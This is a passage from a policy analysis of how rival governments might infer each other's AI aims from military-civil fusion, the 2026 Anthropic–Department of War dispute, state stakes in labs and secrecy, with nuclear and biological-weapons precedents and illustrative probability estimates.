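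The study shows quite well that American officials used institutional evidence of this kind, and that they moved from judging companies to judging a country. But it covers only one pair of countries, and only one side's perceptions of the other, so it can't establish how governments in general interpret each other. It also leaves open whether the officials were right about China.

### Military-civil fusion and the American system

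Chinese leaders have tried to join the military and civilian economies since the 1950s. Under Deng Xiaoping, this mostly meant moving arms factories into commercial work, and by the end of the 1990s more than 80% of the defense sector's output was civilian. US officials worry about the opposite flow, from civilian companies to the military. American success in the 1991 Gulf War persuaded Chinese commanders that they needed advanced electronics and software, and by the 2000s civilian companies were better at both than the defense sector. Hu Jintao proposed "military-civil fusion with Chinese characteristics" in 2007. It became a national strategy under Xi Jinping in 2016, with a central commission overseeing it from 2017.

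How far this has gone depends on what one counts. Few civilian firms work for the Chinese military, but most of the military's AI suppliers appear to be private companies. Kot cites official Chinese sources that put the share of relevant civilian enterprises taking part in military development and production at under 3.5% in 2016. Kot also cites CSET researchers who examined 343 AI contracts that the Chinese military published in 2020, for purposes such as autonomous vehicles, electronic warfare and target recognition. They identified 273 suppliers, of which 60.8% were private technology companies, most of them small and two-thirds founded since 2010.

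The American system has no equivalent slogan, but there is a good argument that it is more integrated. Kot cites the scholar Tai Ming Cheung, who finds that the United States has a larger and more mature "techno-security state" than China and mixes public and private institutions more deeply. The American military recruited university and industrial scientists on a large scale in the Second World War and has drawn on them ever since. It now has offices such as the Defense Innovation Unit to bring commercial products into military use. Kot also quotes another specialist, Elsa Kania, who finds that Chinese planners closely studied the American program and modeled much of their own on it.

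An analyst will therefore rank China as more integrated when scoring strategies and commissions, but may well rank the United States higher when scoring working relationships. Kot doubts that the two countries belong on a single scale. However they are ranked, deep integration is poor evidence of a bid for dominance, because American integration has lasted some eighty years, through arms races and arms control treaties, under presidents with quite different aims for the armed forces.

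The clearer difference is whether a lab can refuse the state. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* describes China's approach as "state steering". Beijing can influence a lab through registration rules, security reviews, procurement and the allocation of computing power, so it has little need to take the lab over. It also has reason to avoid directing a lab too heavily, because the lab could lose its best researchers. The absence of military officers from a Chinese lab's management is therefore only mildly reassuring, since the lab may be independent or the state may not have asked it for anything yet.

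### The dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War

In the United States, a lab's power to refuse was openly disputed in 2026. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out many facts on which the two sides agree. By 2026, Anthropic had a Top Secret facility clearance, which took 18 months of vetting, and had been supplying the Department of War (as the Department of Defense now calls itself) with special models called Claude Gov since March 2025. The terms of use allowed the department to analyze foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations with the models, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

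Those limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic couldn't see what the department typed into Claude, and it couldn't alter or shut down a model the department had deployed.

In the fall of 2025, during talks about putting Claude on a new military platform, the department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of them but kept the two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that surveillance law did not account for what AI makes possible. In January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered that every AI contract include an "any lawful use" clause. On February 24 he met Amodei, called the company's concerns "understandable", and gave it three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, which would treat it as a danger to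 national security and shut it out of defense work. Or he might treat it as essential to national security and invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

Anthropic refused. On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with it. Hegseth signed the formal designation on March 3. The next morning his under secretary, Emil Michael, was still exchanging draft contract language with Amodei and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

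The government's case was about reliability in wartime. Michael told the court that Anthropic's leaders had said in December 2025 that the department would have to call them in real time for permission to depart from one of the prohibitions. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that a supplier of mission-critical AI creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses. Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond its usage terms.

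Anthropic sued in two courts under two statutes and got opposite results. On August 27 Judge Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism, and that Anthropic did not meet the legal definition of a supply chain risk. But on September 25 a panel of the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the company's exclusion under a 2018 procurement security law. The majority held that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority", according to the summary in Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The vote was 2–1, according to *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (Constantin, 2026). On October 13 Anthropic asked for a rehearing, and the case was still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects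 the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

### What a rival could infer from the dispute

A Chinese analyst who had followed this dispute to judge American aims might first note that an American lab could refuse the military at all. However, China has more reason to fear other uses than the two Anthropic refused. A ban on mass surveillance of Americans does not protect people in China, and the contract already allowed offensive cyber operations. The ban on autonomous weapons is more relevant, but it bound only one supplier. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon at about the time of the break. A refusal restrains a government only if every other lab with a good enough model also refuses, or if the government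 cannot do without the lab that refused.

The government's severe reaction is harder to interpret. A state seeking dominance would certainly want to remove a private company's veto over its weapons, but so would many other states. When the D.C. Circuit declined in April to suspend the designation, it stressed that the country was in an active military conflict, and governments at war rarely let suppliers set conditions. If 70% of dominance-seekers and 50% of security-seekers would punish a lab in this situation (the numbers are invented), the likelihood ratio is 1.4. An analyst who began with a 20% probability that the state seeks dominance should then raise it to about 26%.

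In February the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said that the department "has no interest in using AI to conduct mass surveillance of Americans", which he noted is illegal, and that it did not want autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to the radio station WFMD. If that was true, the two prohibitions would have restricted the department little in practice, yet it still fought to remove them. Perhaps it objected to the precedent, since a supplier that can forbid two uses could later forbid more. Or perhaps it wanted to keep the option open, as a state that is hedging would. An analyst can't tell from the public record which explanation is right, but the dispute is slight evidence that the state has not firmly ruled such weapons out.

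The government's later use of Anthropic's models is more informative than the quarrel. By April, according to news reports that Judge Lin cites, the National Security Agency had begun deploying Mythos, a new Anthropic model with strong cybersecurity abilities. The Cairo Review essay mentions reports from early June that the agency was using it to look for vulnerabilities in Chinese networks. Anyone in Beijing who took the blacklisting as a real separation between the lab and the state would have been wrong within weeks. The same essay warns that if Washington treats frontier AI only as an asset to deny to China, Beijing will take every tie between a lab and the government as evidence of containment; the reports about the NSA give Beijing a fairly concrete reason to do so.

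Because Anthropic refused in public, foreign observers learned which uses the department insisted on keeping available. They will not learn this from labs that accept "all lawful uses." Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that the company, in its request for a rehearing, argues that the September ruling leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. If Anthropic is right, future disagreements are more likely to stay private. They may already do so in China, where a lab that turned down the army would have strong reasons not to disclose it. The lack of known refusals there is therefore not good evidence that every lab has agreed.

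### The Atomic Energy Commission

Civilian control of the American nuclear program did not indicate peaceful aims, even though nobody was hiding anything. After the Second World War, Americans argued over who should run the program, which the army had built. The War Department backed a bill that would have allowed military officers to run it, and many of the scientists who had made the bomb campaigned against the bill. Congress chose civilian control in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. On January 1, 1947, the army handed its nuclear laboratories and factories to the Atomic Energy Commission, a body of five civilians. Its first chairman, David Lilienthal, had run a public electricity and flood-control agency in Tennessee.

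The United States had about a dozen atomic bombs that year, roughly 300 in 1950, and more than 31,000 nuclear weapons in 1967. The commission was in charge of producing them throughout. A foreign observer who took the transfer as a turn toward peaceful uses would have been badly wrong.

The four meanings of control help explain this. Civilians commanded the laboratories, but the armed forces were still the customer and stated how many weapons they needed. The law required the president to approve production at least once a year, and civilian managers then filled the orders efficiently.

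The civilians who ran the U.S. Atomic Energy Commission could object to a weapons program but could not refuse to carry it out. In October 1949, two months after the first Soviet nuclear test, the commission's scientific advisers under J. Robert Oppenheimer recommended against an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb. Three of the five commissioners, including the chairman, David Lilienthal, also opposed it. President Truman overruled them in January 1950, and the United States tested its first full-scale hydrogen device in November 1952. Truman's decision was much stronger evidence of American aims than the commission's civilian status.

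Civilian control did affect who held the finished weapons. The commission kept custody of them at first, and in 1948 Truman turned down the military's request to take over, although the armed forces acquired most of the stockpile during the following decade. Civilian custody made it harder for a general to use a bomb without the president's order. That matters for assessing the risk of unauthorized use, but a government can guard against that risk whatever its aims.

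### Biopreparat

The Soviet Union went further and used a civilian agency to disguise a biological weapons program. In 1972 it signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing and producing such weapons, and at about the same time it began to expand its own program. Much of the new work went to Biopreparat, an organization founded in the early 1970s that officially belonged to the civilian microbiological industry. Biopreparat made vaccines and other medical products, but it also developed anthrax, plague and smallpox as weapons. At its height it employed tens of thousands of people.

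Civilians were nominally in command, but a general ran the organization, and the Ministry of Defense funded it and set its tasks. An outsider with access to Kot's company-level measures would have quickly noticed the military leadership and funding, but the Soviet state kept that information secret. The buildings were not much help either, because fermenters that grow bacteria for a vaccine look like those that grow them for a weapon.

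Western governments had suspicions for years, but the decisive evidence came from Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, who defected to Britain in 1989 and described the program. When American and British experts visited four Biopreparat sites in January 1991, their hosts still denied that any offensive work had taken place. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the program in 1992.

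Biopreparat's disguise was relatively cheap because its civilian half made medicines that patients needed, whereas a state that pretended to have a civilian missile industry would have to waste money on it. A commercial AI lab would be an even better cover because it could pay for itself and sell nearly the same product to military and civilian customers. Keeping the secret might be harder, however, because frontier labs employ many people who change jobs often and could talk. The West learned about Biopreparat from insiders who talked.

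Both cases are well known partly because the civilian label was misleading, so they are poor evidence of how often that happens. Most civilian agencies are what they appear to be. After the superpowers moved their long-range missiles into silos, observers could check the civilian label physically, because they could tell missiles from space rockets by their location. Physical checks were much less reliable for uranium plants and fermenters, and they are less reliable still for data centers.

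### How much weight civilian control can bear

Almost every government with advanced AI has a reason to leave its labs in civilian hands, because that is where the engineers and customers are. If 90% of security-seeking states and 80% of dominance-seeking states do so, civilian control favors security by a ratio of only 1.1 to 1. An analyst who initially put the probability of dominance-seeking at 20% should then lower it to about 18%. Military control is rarer and is stronger evidence. On the same figures, 20% of dominance-seekers and 10% of security-seekers have it, a ratio of 2 to 1, so observing it should raise the analyst's estimate from 20% to 33%. Even this evidence is not conclusive. A weak state with few private investors might put its army in charge because no one else could pay for the computers.

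A change in who controls a lab may reveal more about a state's aims than the existing arrangement does. If a government moved a successful commercial lab under its defense ministry in peacetime, the lab would lose customers and probably staff, so the government would need a reason that outweighed those losses. A move to civilian control is less disruptive and weaker evidence of a state's aims, because a ministry can quickly transfer a lab to a civilian agency and keep sending it the same orders. The American armed forces, for example, kept ordering bombs after the civilian Atomic Energy Commission took over nuclear weapons production in 1947.

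A lab's power to refuse the government would be better evidence if it met three conditions. The refusal has to cover a use that rivals fear, such as attacks on their nuclear command systems. It has to bind every lab capable of doing the work. And overriding it has to harm the government, for example through a loss in court or the departure of engineers it can't replace. Anthropic's prohibitions only partly met the first condition and did not meet the second. Whether they meet the third depends partly on the D.C. Circuit.

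## State ownership and national AI projects

A government that owned its country's frontier labs would not have to bargain with them over usage terms, as the Department of War did with Anthropic. Outsiders can also usually find out who owns a company from its filings or the law that nationalized it. But ownership is a limited indicator, because a government can get most of an owner's powers without buying or seizing anything.

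*Soft nationalization* means growing government control over privately owned labs without taking ownership, but writers use the phrase loosely. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) applies "soft" to equity stakes and profit-sharing deals. The Cairo Review applies it to reporting rules, government access to models and influence over their release, and describes it as already underway in the United States. The table below lists equity stakes as a separate step because even a small stake makes the state an owner.

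### From reporting duties to takeover

| Step | What the state can newly do | What an outsider can see |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting duties | Learn who is training large models, and where | The rule, but seldom the reports |
| Pre-release access | Test a model, and perhaps use it, before the public can | The rule, and sometimes which labs take part |
| Release conditions | Delay a model or choose its users | The effect, because customers lose access or never get it |
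| Priority on computing power | Decide whose training runs go first | Very little, unless a lab or cloud provider complains |
| Equity stake | Collect profits, and perhaps vote or appoint directors | The size of the stake and usually its terms |
| Full takeover | Set the research program, replace managers, close projects | The legal change, but not the research that follows |

Governments need not take these steps in order, and they can reverse them. In 2023 the Biden administration used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law for mobilizing industry, to make developers report safety-test results and large computing clusters. President Trump revoked the executive order that established these requirements on his first day back in office.

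A government's priority claim on computing power can constrain private labs without changing who owns or manages them. If a country has enough chips to train three frontier models at a time and its government reserves capacity for two, the private labs must compete for what remains. The Defense Production Act already lets a US president put government orders ahead of private ones. The Cairo Review expects priority access to hardware and power to come at a later stage of American control, along with classified development work and secure sites for selected models. Foreign observers monitoring the data centers by satellite could miss the change because the buildings and their power use would stay the same.

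A full takeover would be much easier to notice, and in the United States it would be hard to carry out. President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills in April 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and within two months the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do so without Congress.

### The American steps of 2026

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on government access to AI models before their release. He had abruptly postponed a nearly identical draft in late May (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). Under the final text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". The developer of such a model may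 give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners. The draft had allowed 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware. The developer may also let the government help choose those partners.

The order expressly creates no licensing requirement. The administration may have lacked the power to impose one, so a foreign analyst could be wrong to read its absence as restraint. A specialist quoted in SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models* says Washington is building a voluntary route because no statute yet supports a mandatory one.

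It is doubtful whether the route will stay voluntary. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) warned that the new arrangements could become something companies are expected to comply with. Three weeks after the order, the White House was publicly pressing Meta to submit its models for review, as Hale (2026) reported in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*. The Cairo Review mentions reports that several AI executives now believe the government expects early access and continuous consultation before major launches.

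Ropes & Gray also flagged the choice of an intelligence agency to lead the evaluations. The NSA defends American networks and breaks into foreign ones, and a month with an unreleased model could help with either job. The order provides for conditions on confidentiality and use, but foreigners can't see what they are. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the administration met its August 1 deadline for writing the detailed framework, then declined to disclose the contents. CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) that the administration had still not published them on September 10.

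The next formal step was a commitment to internal controls and outside audits, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on September 30. It gave the state no new power, and Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no means of enforcing it.

By then the government had shown that it could stop a release without a licensing system. On June 12, ten days after the executive order, Anthropic received an export control directive covering Fable 5, its most capable public model, and Mythos 5, the restricted version. The directive barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using either model inside or outside the United States. To be sure of complying, the company disabled both models for every customer. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend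 access* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details. The company understood that someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards against hacking, but it considered the software flaws found this way to be minor and discoverable with other public models.

The restriction lasted 18 days, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). Some American operators of critical infrastructure regained access to Mythos 5 first, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1.

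Several motives could have produced this episode. A government seeking dominance might want to keep a strong model out of foreign hands, but it would be odd for it to restore worldwide access after less than three weeks. A government worried about hackers would plausibly act as Washington did, closing access until it was satisfied and then reopening it. Officials may also have wanted to punish Anthropic, since they were already in a bitter dispute with the company. But *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Washington had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, so punishment is probably not the whole explanation. Axios found it unclear what Anthropic had changed to satisfy the Commerce Department, so outsiders cannot check the official reason.

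The talks about government stakes began with OpenAI. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had been privately suggesting a stake to officials well before Senator Bernie Sanders made public ownership a political issue in June, according to Fortune (2026). Sanders wants a one-time 50% tax on large AI companies, payable in stock. Trump said he was interested in a "partnership" that would let Americans benefit from AI's success. In early July, OpenAI was considering giving the government 5% and hoped other labs would do the same, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026). Tom's Hardware found no sign that Google, Meta or Anthropic would join. Reports in June said Anthropic was also in preliminary talks, but PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026) contradicted them a month later. In November, Wu's *Scaling Sovereign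 Wealth* (2026) was still comparing ways the government might acquire such stakes.

OpenAI's offer became public days after the US government had delayed GPT-5.6. Axios pointed out that a government with a stake would have a financial interest in decisions about whether to limit the release of an OpenAI model. OpenAI may have wanted a friendlier regulator. If so, the offer is evidence of OpenAI's aims, and the main evidence of the government's aims would be the terms it demanded.

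### How Beijing steers without seizing

Chinese authorities have more ways to influence a private lab. The Communist Party's constitution calls for a party organization in any company with three or more party members. This gives officials a channel into the firm for information and advice, though outsiders rarely learn how much the managers listen.

Governments can hold a *golden share*, a small stake with special rights attached. In 2021 a fund backed by China's internet regulator took 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and gained the right to appoint one of its three directors. ByteDance, best known for TikTok, also trains the Doubao AI models. The American government bought about 10% of the chipmaker Intel in 2025, but it got no board seat and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. The size of a stake is therefore a poor measure of control. The American government also took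 a golden share in U.S. Steel in 2025, with a veto over certain plant closures, before letting a Japanese company buy the firm.

China has required filings for generative AI services since 2023, and the government can delay a release by not accepting the filing. It can also influence labs through computing power. The Cairo Review reports that centrally owned state companies are under pressure to expand their data centers, and that China's latest five-year plan provides for the state to buy computing services, evaluate models, and monitor and dispatch computing power nationally. A lab that depends on this capacity has a reason to stay on good terms with whoever allocates it.

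These tools leave Beijing with little need to take the labs over, and a takeover could drive away their best researchers. The Cairo Review adds that the labs depend on commercial customers, contact with foreign developers and freedom to experiment. A lab that answered mainly to bureaucrats could fall behind even with privileged access to state computing. As evidence, the essay cites a 2025 law promoting private business and policy documents about better pay for researchers and easier movement between companies and institutes. These are only official statements, but the concern about losing talent is believable, since a government that didn't share it would have little reason to keep promising to reward researchers.

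Private ownership alone doesn't show whether Beijing is afraid of damaging its labs or already gets what it wants from them. Beijing's response to a leading lab refusing an important request would show which is true. The Cairo Review lists five conditions under which Beijing might take harder measures: such a refusal, a major safety or political incident, a war or sanctions crisis, evidence that American labs had crossed a dangerous threshold first, and loss of control over the computing that Chinese labs use. Even then, it expects tighter licensing and compulsory access before expropriation. Most of these conditions are defensive or domestic, so a Chinese takeover of the labs would not necessarily mean that Beijing had decided to seek dominance.

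More state control does not always come with more military use. The essay finds no evidence that China's AI labs are deeply involved in its military-industrial complex, while Anthropic has placed engineers inside the NSA to help with cyber operations against China. The comparison is rough because Chinese military work would be harder for outsiders to find. Each side tends to assume the worst about the other's arrangements. Chinese analysts cite the engineers at the NSA as proof that Washington will not let private values override its security demands, and American analysts often treat state steering in China as de facto nationalization.

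### Four purposes for one national project

If a government went further and merged its leading labs into a single national project, many foreigners would assume that it was racing for dominance, and there is a decent case for that. Three labs with 200,000 chips each can train three competing models, whereas one project with all 600,000 can put three times as much computing power into a single model. The project can also share every lab's discoveries with all the researchers and assign those researchers to military problems. The obvious precedent is the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. An army general ran it, and the chemical company DuPont built and operated its plutonium plants for its costs plus a fee of one dollar.

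But a state that wants dominance also wants the best models, and a merger might not produce them. R Street's essay argues that officials would have to choose which firms and technical approaches to support, which competition now determines. A dominance-seeking government that accepted this argument would leave its labs private and buy their products. Foreign observers therefore shouldn't be much reassured when a state does not nationalize its labs.

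A government might instead merge its labs because it fears the technology. Competing labs have a reason to hurry, since any lab that stops to test may lose customers to one that doesn't. A single project could slow down without losing ground to a domestic competitor, and would have fewer copies of its models to guard. American officials proposed something similar for nuclear energy in the Acheson–Lilienthal report of March 1946, which recommended that an international authority own or control the world's uranium mines and bomb-capable plants. Under the version Bernard Baruch presented to the United Nations that June, the United States would have kept its bombs until the controls were working. The Soviet government saw the plan as a way to preserve the American monopoly and rejected it. Other governments are likely to suspect the same of a safety project that leaves its owner ahead, even if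 its founders are sincere.

A state may also take ownership for a more ordinary reason, to share the gains with the public. Norway set up a state oil company in 1972 so that the country would benefit from its offshore fields, and few people saw this as a bid to dominate Europe. *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* (Wilkins and Tucker 2026) defends government stakes in major companies on civic grounds. Sanders's office valued his proposed fund at $7 trillion, enough to pay every American $1,000 a year. Paying about 340 million people would take $340 billion a year, or roughly 5% of the fund. A 5% stake in the same companies, instead of 50%, would pay each person about $100 a year.

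The Sanders bill also shows that a proposal can create powers very different from its purpose. The bill is meant to share wealth, but according to Tom's Hardware, its fund would hold half of the voting shares. This would give the government more formal control over AI companies than any of Washington's national security measures of 2026. A later president with different aims might find a way to use that control, so a rival would have reason to worry even if it believed Sanders.

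The fourth possibility is industrial rescue. Frontier labs spend enormous sums, and Fortune suggested that talk of government stakes might be a prelude to a large taxpayer investment in unprofitable companies. In *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, Zuckerman (2026) suspects that the labs want insurance against losses, regulation and Chinese competition. *Donald Trump, Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman are all talking* (Cappelletti and Kim, 2026) describes two recent precedents. Intel was struggling when the government took its stake, and the administration considered taking over Spirit Airlines before the airline closed. OpenAI's offer doesn't yet look like a rescue, because the company would be giving shares away rather than selling them for cash. But it could make a later rescue more likely, because the government would then have an investment to protect.

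Nationalizations often mix these motives. When the engine maker Rolls-Royce collapsed in 1971, a British government that had promised not to save failing companies nationalized it anyway, partly to save jobs and partly because the air force needed its engines.

### Telling the purposes apart

The four purposes would probably produce projects that differ in a few visible ways.

| Feature | Race for dominance | Safety and security | Public share of the gains | Industrial rescue |
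|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who heads it | A defense or intelligence official, or a lab chief who reports to one | A regulator or senior scientist | A finance ministry or fund manager | A finance ministry, often with the old managers |
| Must rival labs close? | The strongest must join | All must join or stop large training runs | No | No, and the state takes the weakest |
| May outsiders inspect? | No | Yes, at least independent domestic experts | Financial auditors only | Auditors and creditors |
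| Who receives the returns? | Mainly the armed forces and spy agencies, as new capabilities | Few returns at first, because releases are slow | Households or the public budget | Creditors, then taxpayers if the state sells at a profit |

The treatment of rival labs is the most useful feature for distinguishing the race and safety purposes from the other two. A government that only wants dividends has no reason to shut down competing companies and would lose money by doing so, but a government motivated by racing or safety might close them. A racing government would move the closed labs' chips into its own project, while one motivated by safety might leave many of them idle or restrict them to smaller models.

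Inspection helps more in telling whether a government merged its labs for safety or to race. A government that wants safety needs someone outside the project to tell it whether the project is safe, whereas a racing government gains less from an outside inspector and risks a leak. Foreign inspectors would be even better evidence of a safety aim, but their absence proves little, because Vaynman and Volpe's argument about AI inspections also applies to states that sincerely want safety.

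Who heads the project and how its returns are distributed are easier indicators to fake. A state seeking dominance can appoint a respected scientist as head while giving the orders through a committee. It can also pay its citizens a dividend. An annual dividend of $100 a person would cost the United States about $34 billion a year, a small expense if it convinces foreigners that the project exists to enrich households.

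By the table's indicators, the American talks on equity stakes do not suggest a race. Altman took his idea to the president and the secretaries of commerce and the treasury, no lab would have had to close, and households were supposed to receive the returns. The June executive order looks different because it gives the NSA a central role and households nothing. The two measures may have little to do with each other, so a foreign analyst could be wrong to read them as a single American plan to nationalize AI.

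### The cost of faking or reversing a takeover

A genuine takeover would be very expensive. *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (Axios, 2026) uses a $3 trillion company to illustrate what a small stake would be worth. Buying the whole company would cost more than 40% of annual US federal spending, and the Constitution requires the government to compensate owners for property it takes. The state would also risk lawsuits and the loss of engineers who could earn more elsewhere. A government is therefore unlikely to take over a company just to make foreigners overestimate its determination.

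A government can easily give a false reason for taking over its AI labs. If it nationalized them to race, it can say it did so for safety, and the buildings, staff and budget would look much the same. Hiding control is also fairly easy, because a state can leave the shareholders in place and get what it wants through contracts, early access and the allocation of chips.

A government can reverse a nationalization, though seldom quickly. President Wilson took over the American railroads in December 1917 to move troops and supplies, and the government returned them to private control in March 1920. Britain nationalized most of its steel industry in 1951, began selling it back in 1953, renationalized it in 1967 and privatized it again in 1988. Handing back an AI company may not undo much, because the state can return the models and still keep a copy, which is impossible with a railroad or a steel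 mill.

A large, slow and public step such as nationalizing AI labs helps distinguish between two types of state only if one type is less willing to take it. A security-seeking government that feared a catastrophe, or an enemy's lead, might nationalize its labs as readily as a dominance-seeking one. Suppose that 30% of dominance-seekers and 20% of security-seekers would do so in some situation (these numbers are invented). The likelihood ratio is then 1.5, so seeing a state nationalize its labs would raise a 20% estimate that it seeks dominance to 27%.

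How a state sets up a nationalized project can matter more than the takeover itself. Suppose the new project has a general in charge, absorbs the strongest labs, admits no inspectors and sells nothing to the public. If half of dominance-seeking states' projects would have all four features, and only a tenth of security-seeking states' projects would, the likelihood ratio is 5, and the estimated probability that the state seeks dominance rises from 27% to 65%. If the project doesn't have all four, the estimate falls to about 17%, slightly below where it stood before the takeover.

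## Secrecy and the treatment of AI as a security matter

Early in 1942 Georgy Flyorov, a physicist serving as a Soviet air force lieutenant, searched foreign physics journals for new research on uranium. Two years earlier he had helped discover that uranium nuclei sometimes split on their own. Articles on nuclear fission had appeared regularly before the war, but now he could find none. According to the encyclopedia entry *Flerov, Georgii Nikolaevich*, he concluded that foreign governments had made the subject secret because they were building an atomic bomb. In April he wrote to Stalin, urging the Soviet Union to start its own work. A 1995 review of David Holloway's history *Stalin and the Bomb* in The New York Review of Books notes that Flyorov had guessed correctly about the Americans.

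The letter may not have changed much. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov* says it is unclear whether Stalin ever saw it. Moscow also had a stolen British report that judged a bomb feasible. In the same museum's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), Holloway says the report arrived in October 1941 and prompted no action, partly because Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected disinformation. Flyorov's evidence was less open to that suspicion, because Britain could more easily have forged and planted one report than persuaded dozens of physicists in two countries to stop publishing just to mislead Moscow.

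The inference worked because physicists had strong reasons to publish. In 1939 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, tried to get physicists outside the dictatorships to withhold their fission results. Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris declined. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) reports that they believed in open science, expected others to publish first if they held back, and feared losing the money they needed for nuclear power research. A whole field would probably give up such rewards only for something important. It also helped that Flyorov was an expert who knew what was missing. His own discovery had drawn almost no response abroad, and the American weapons scientist Herbert York thought this silence helped convince the Soviets, according to JF Ptak Science Books, a bookseller's blog.

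But the silence began long before there was much of a program. Atomic Archive's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the U.S. government's 1945 history of the project, says American scientists set up a voluntary censorship committee in the spring of 1940. Journal editors sent it papers they were unsure about publishing, and the committee decided whether to print them. At that point the army and navy had provided $6,000 for uranium research. By November 1941 the government had approved sixteen projects costing about $300,000, while a single radar laboratory had a budget of several million. The government decided to expand the work only in December 1941. An observer who used Flyorov's reasoning in the summer of 1940 would have inferred a major program about a year and a half before that decision.

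The war had also shrunk physics journals in general. Most American physicists had moved to military work, and the Smyth Report says this soon left the committee with almost nothing to review. A wartime item in TIME reported that *The Physical Review*, the main American physics journal, had gone from two issues a month to one. It also reported that the country's scientific academies had announced voluntary censorship of all scientific publications, so the public could know that the censorship existed.

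Flyorov inferred from the missing papers that an American program existed, but their absence did not reveal its aims. The physicists who first withheld papers in the United States were mostly refugees who feared a German bomb, and the same papers would have been missing if they had sought world domination.

### The parts of secrecy

A lab or a government can close off its AI work in several ways. A lab may stop publishing its methods or withhold a model's *weights*, the numbers that training produces and that are needed to run the model. A government can classify research, which makes disclosure a crime, and require staff to pass background checks for security clearances. Both labs and governments can restrict employees' travel, refuse to hire foreigners or turn away foreign investors.

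Some of these indicators are easy to observe from outside. Anyone can check whether a model is available to download, and job advertisements often say whether applicants need a clearance or a particular nationality. Travel limits usually become known through leaks. Classification is the hardest to judge because it can conceal that a project exists.

Labs generally choose what to publish, and only governments classify information, so a single secrecy score would mix companies' aims with those of states.

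### Chinese passports and Chinese models

In May 2026 Bloomberg reported that people doing advanced AI work at private Chinese companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, needed official approval to travel abroad. The restrictions covered founders, researchers and executives, although it was unclear whether seniority or role determined who was included (Nusca, 2026, *China restricts travel for top AI talent*). Some employees had to hand their passports to their employers on the grounds that they might have access to state or commercial secrets. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* reports that some employers present this as company policy and others as government guidance, and that the difference is blurred in practice.

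Beijing has also restricted foreign investment and acquisitions. In April it told leading AI firms, including Moonshot AI, StepFun and ByteDance, to reject American capital unless they had clearance. It ordered Meta to undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, a Singapore-based AI company founded in China, and barred the company's founders from leaving the country. Since July 1, new rules have restricted sending technical staff abroad or giving technical guidance across borders when this relates to prohibited exports, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy*.

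Yet Chinese labs have continued to give their models away. DeepSeek released the weights of its R1 model in January 2025, along with a paper on how it trained the model. Alibaba and Moonshot also publish the weights of strong models. The leading American companies, by contrast, keep the weights of their best models private. When OpenAI introduced GPT-4 in 2023, it also withheld the model's size, hardware and training method, citing competition and safety. But an American researcher without a security clearance can normally resign and take a job in another country.

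China will seem more secretive than the United States to an American analyst who judges by restrictions on AI researchers' passports, but less secretive to a Chinese analyst who judges by whether companies publish their model weights.

The Chinese government could reasonably let companies publish their models and still worry about losing senior researchers. A published model gives rivals a finished product, but a senior researcher also knows which approaches failed, which tricks the paper left out and what the lab plans to try next. Publishing the models fits poorly with an effort to hide how good Chinese AI is, since anyone can download and test them.

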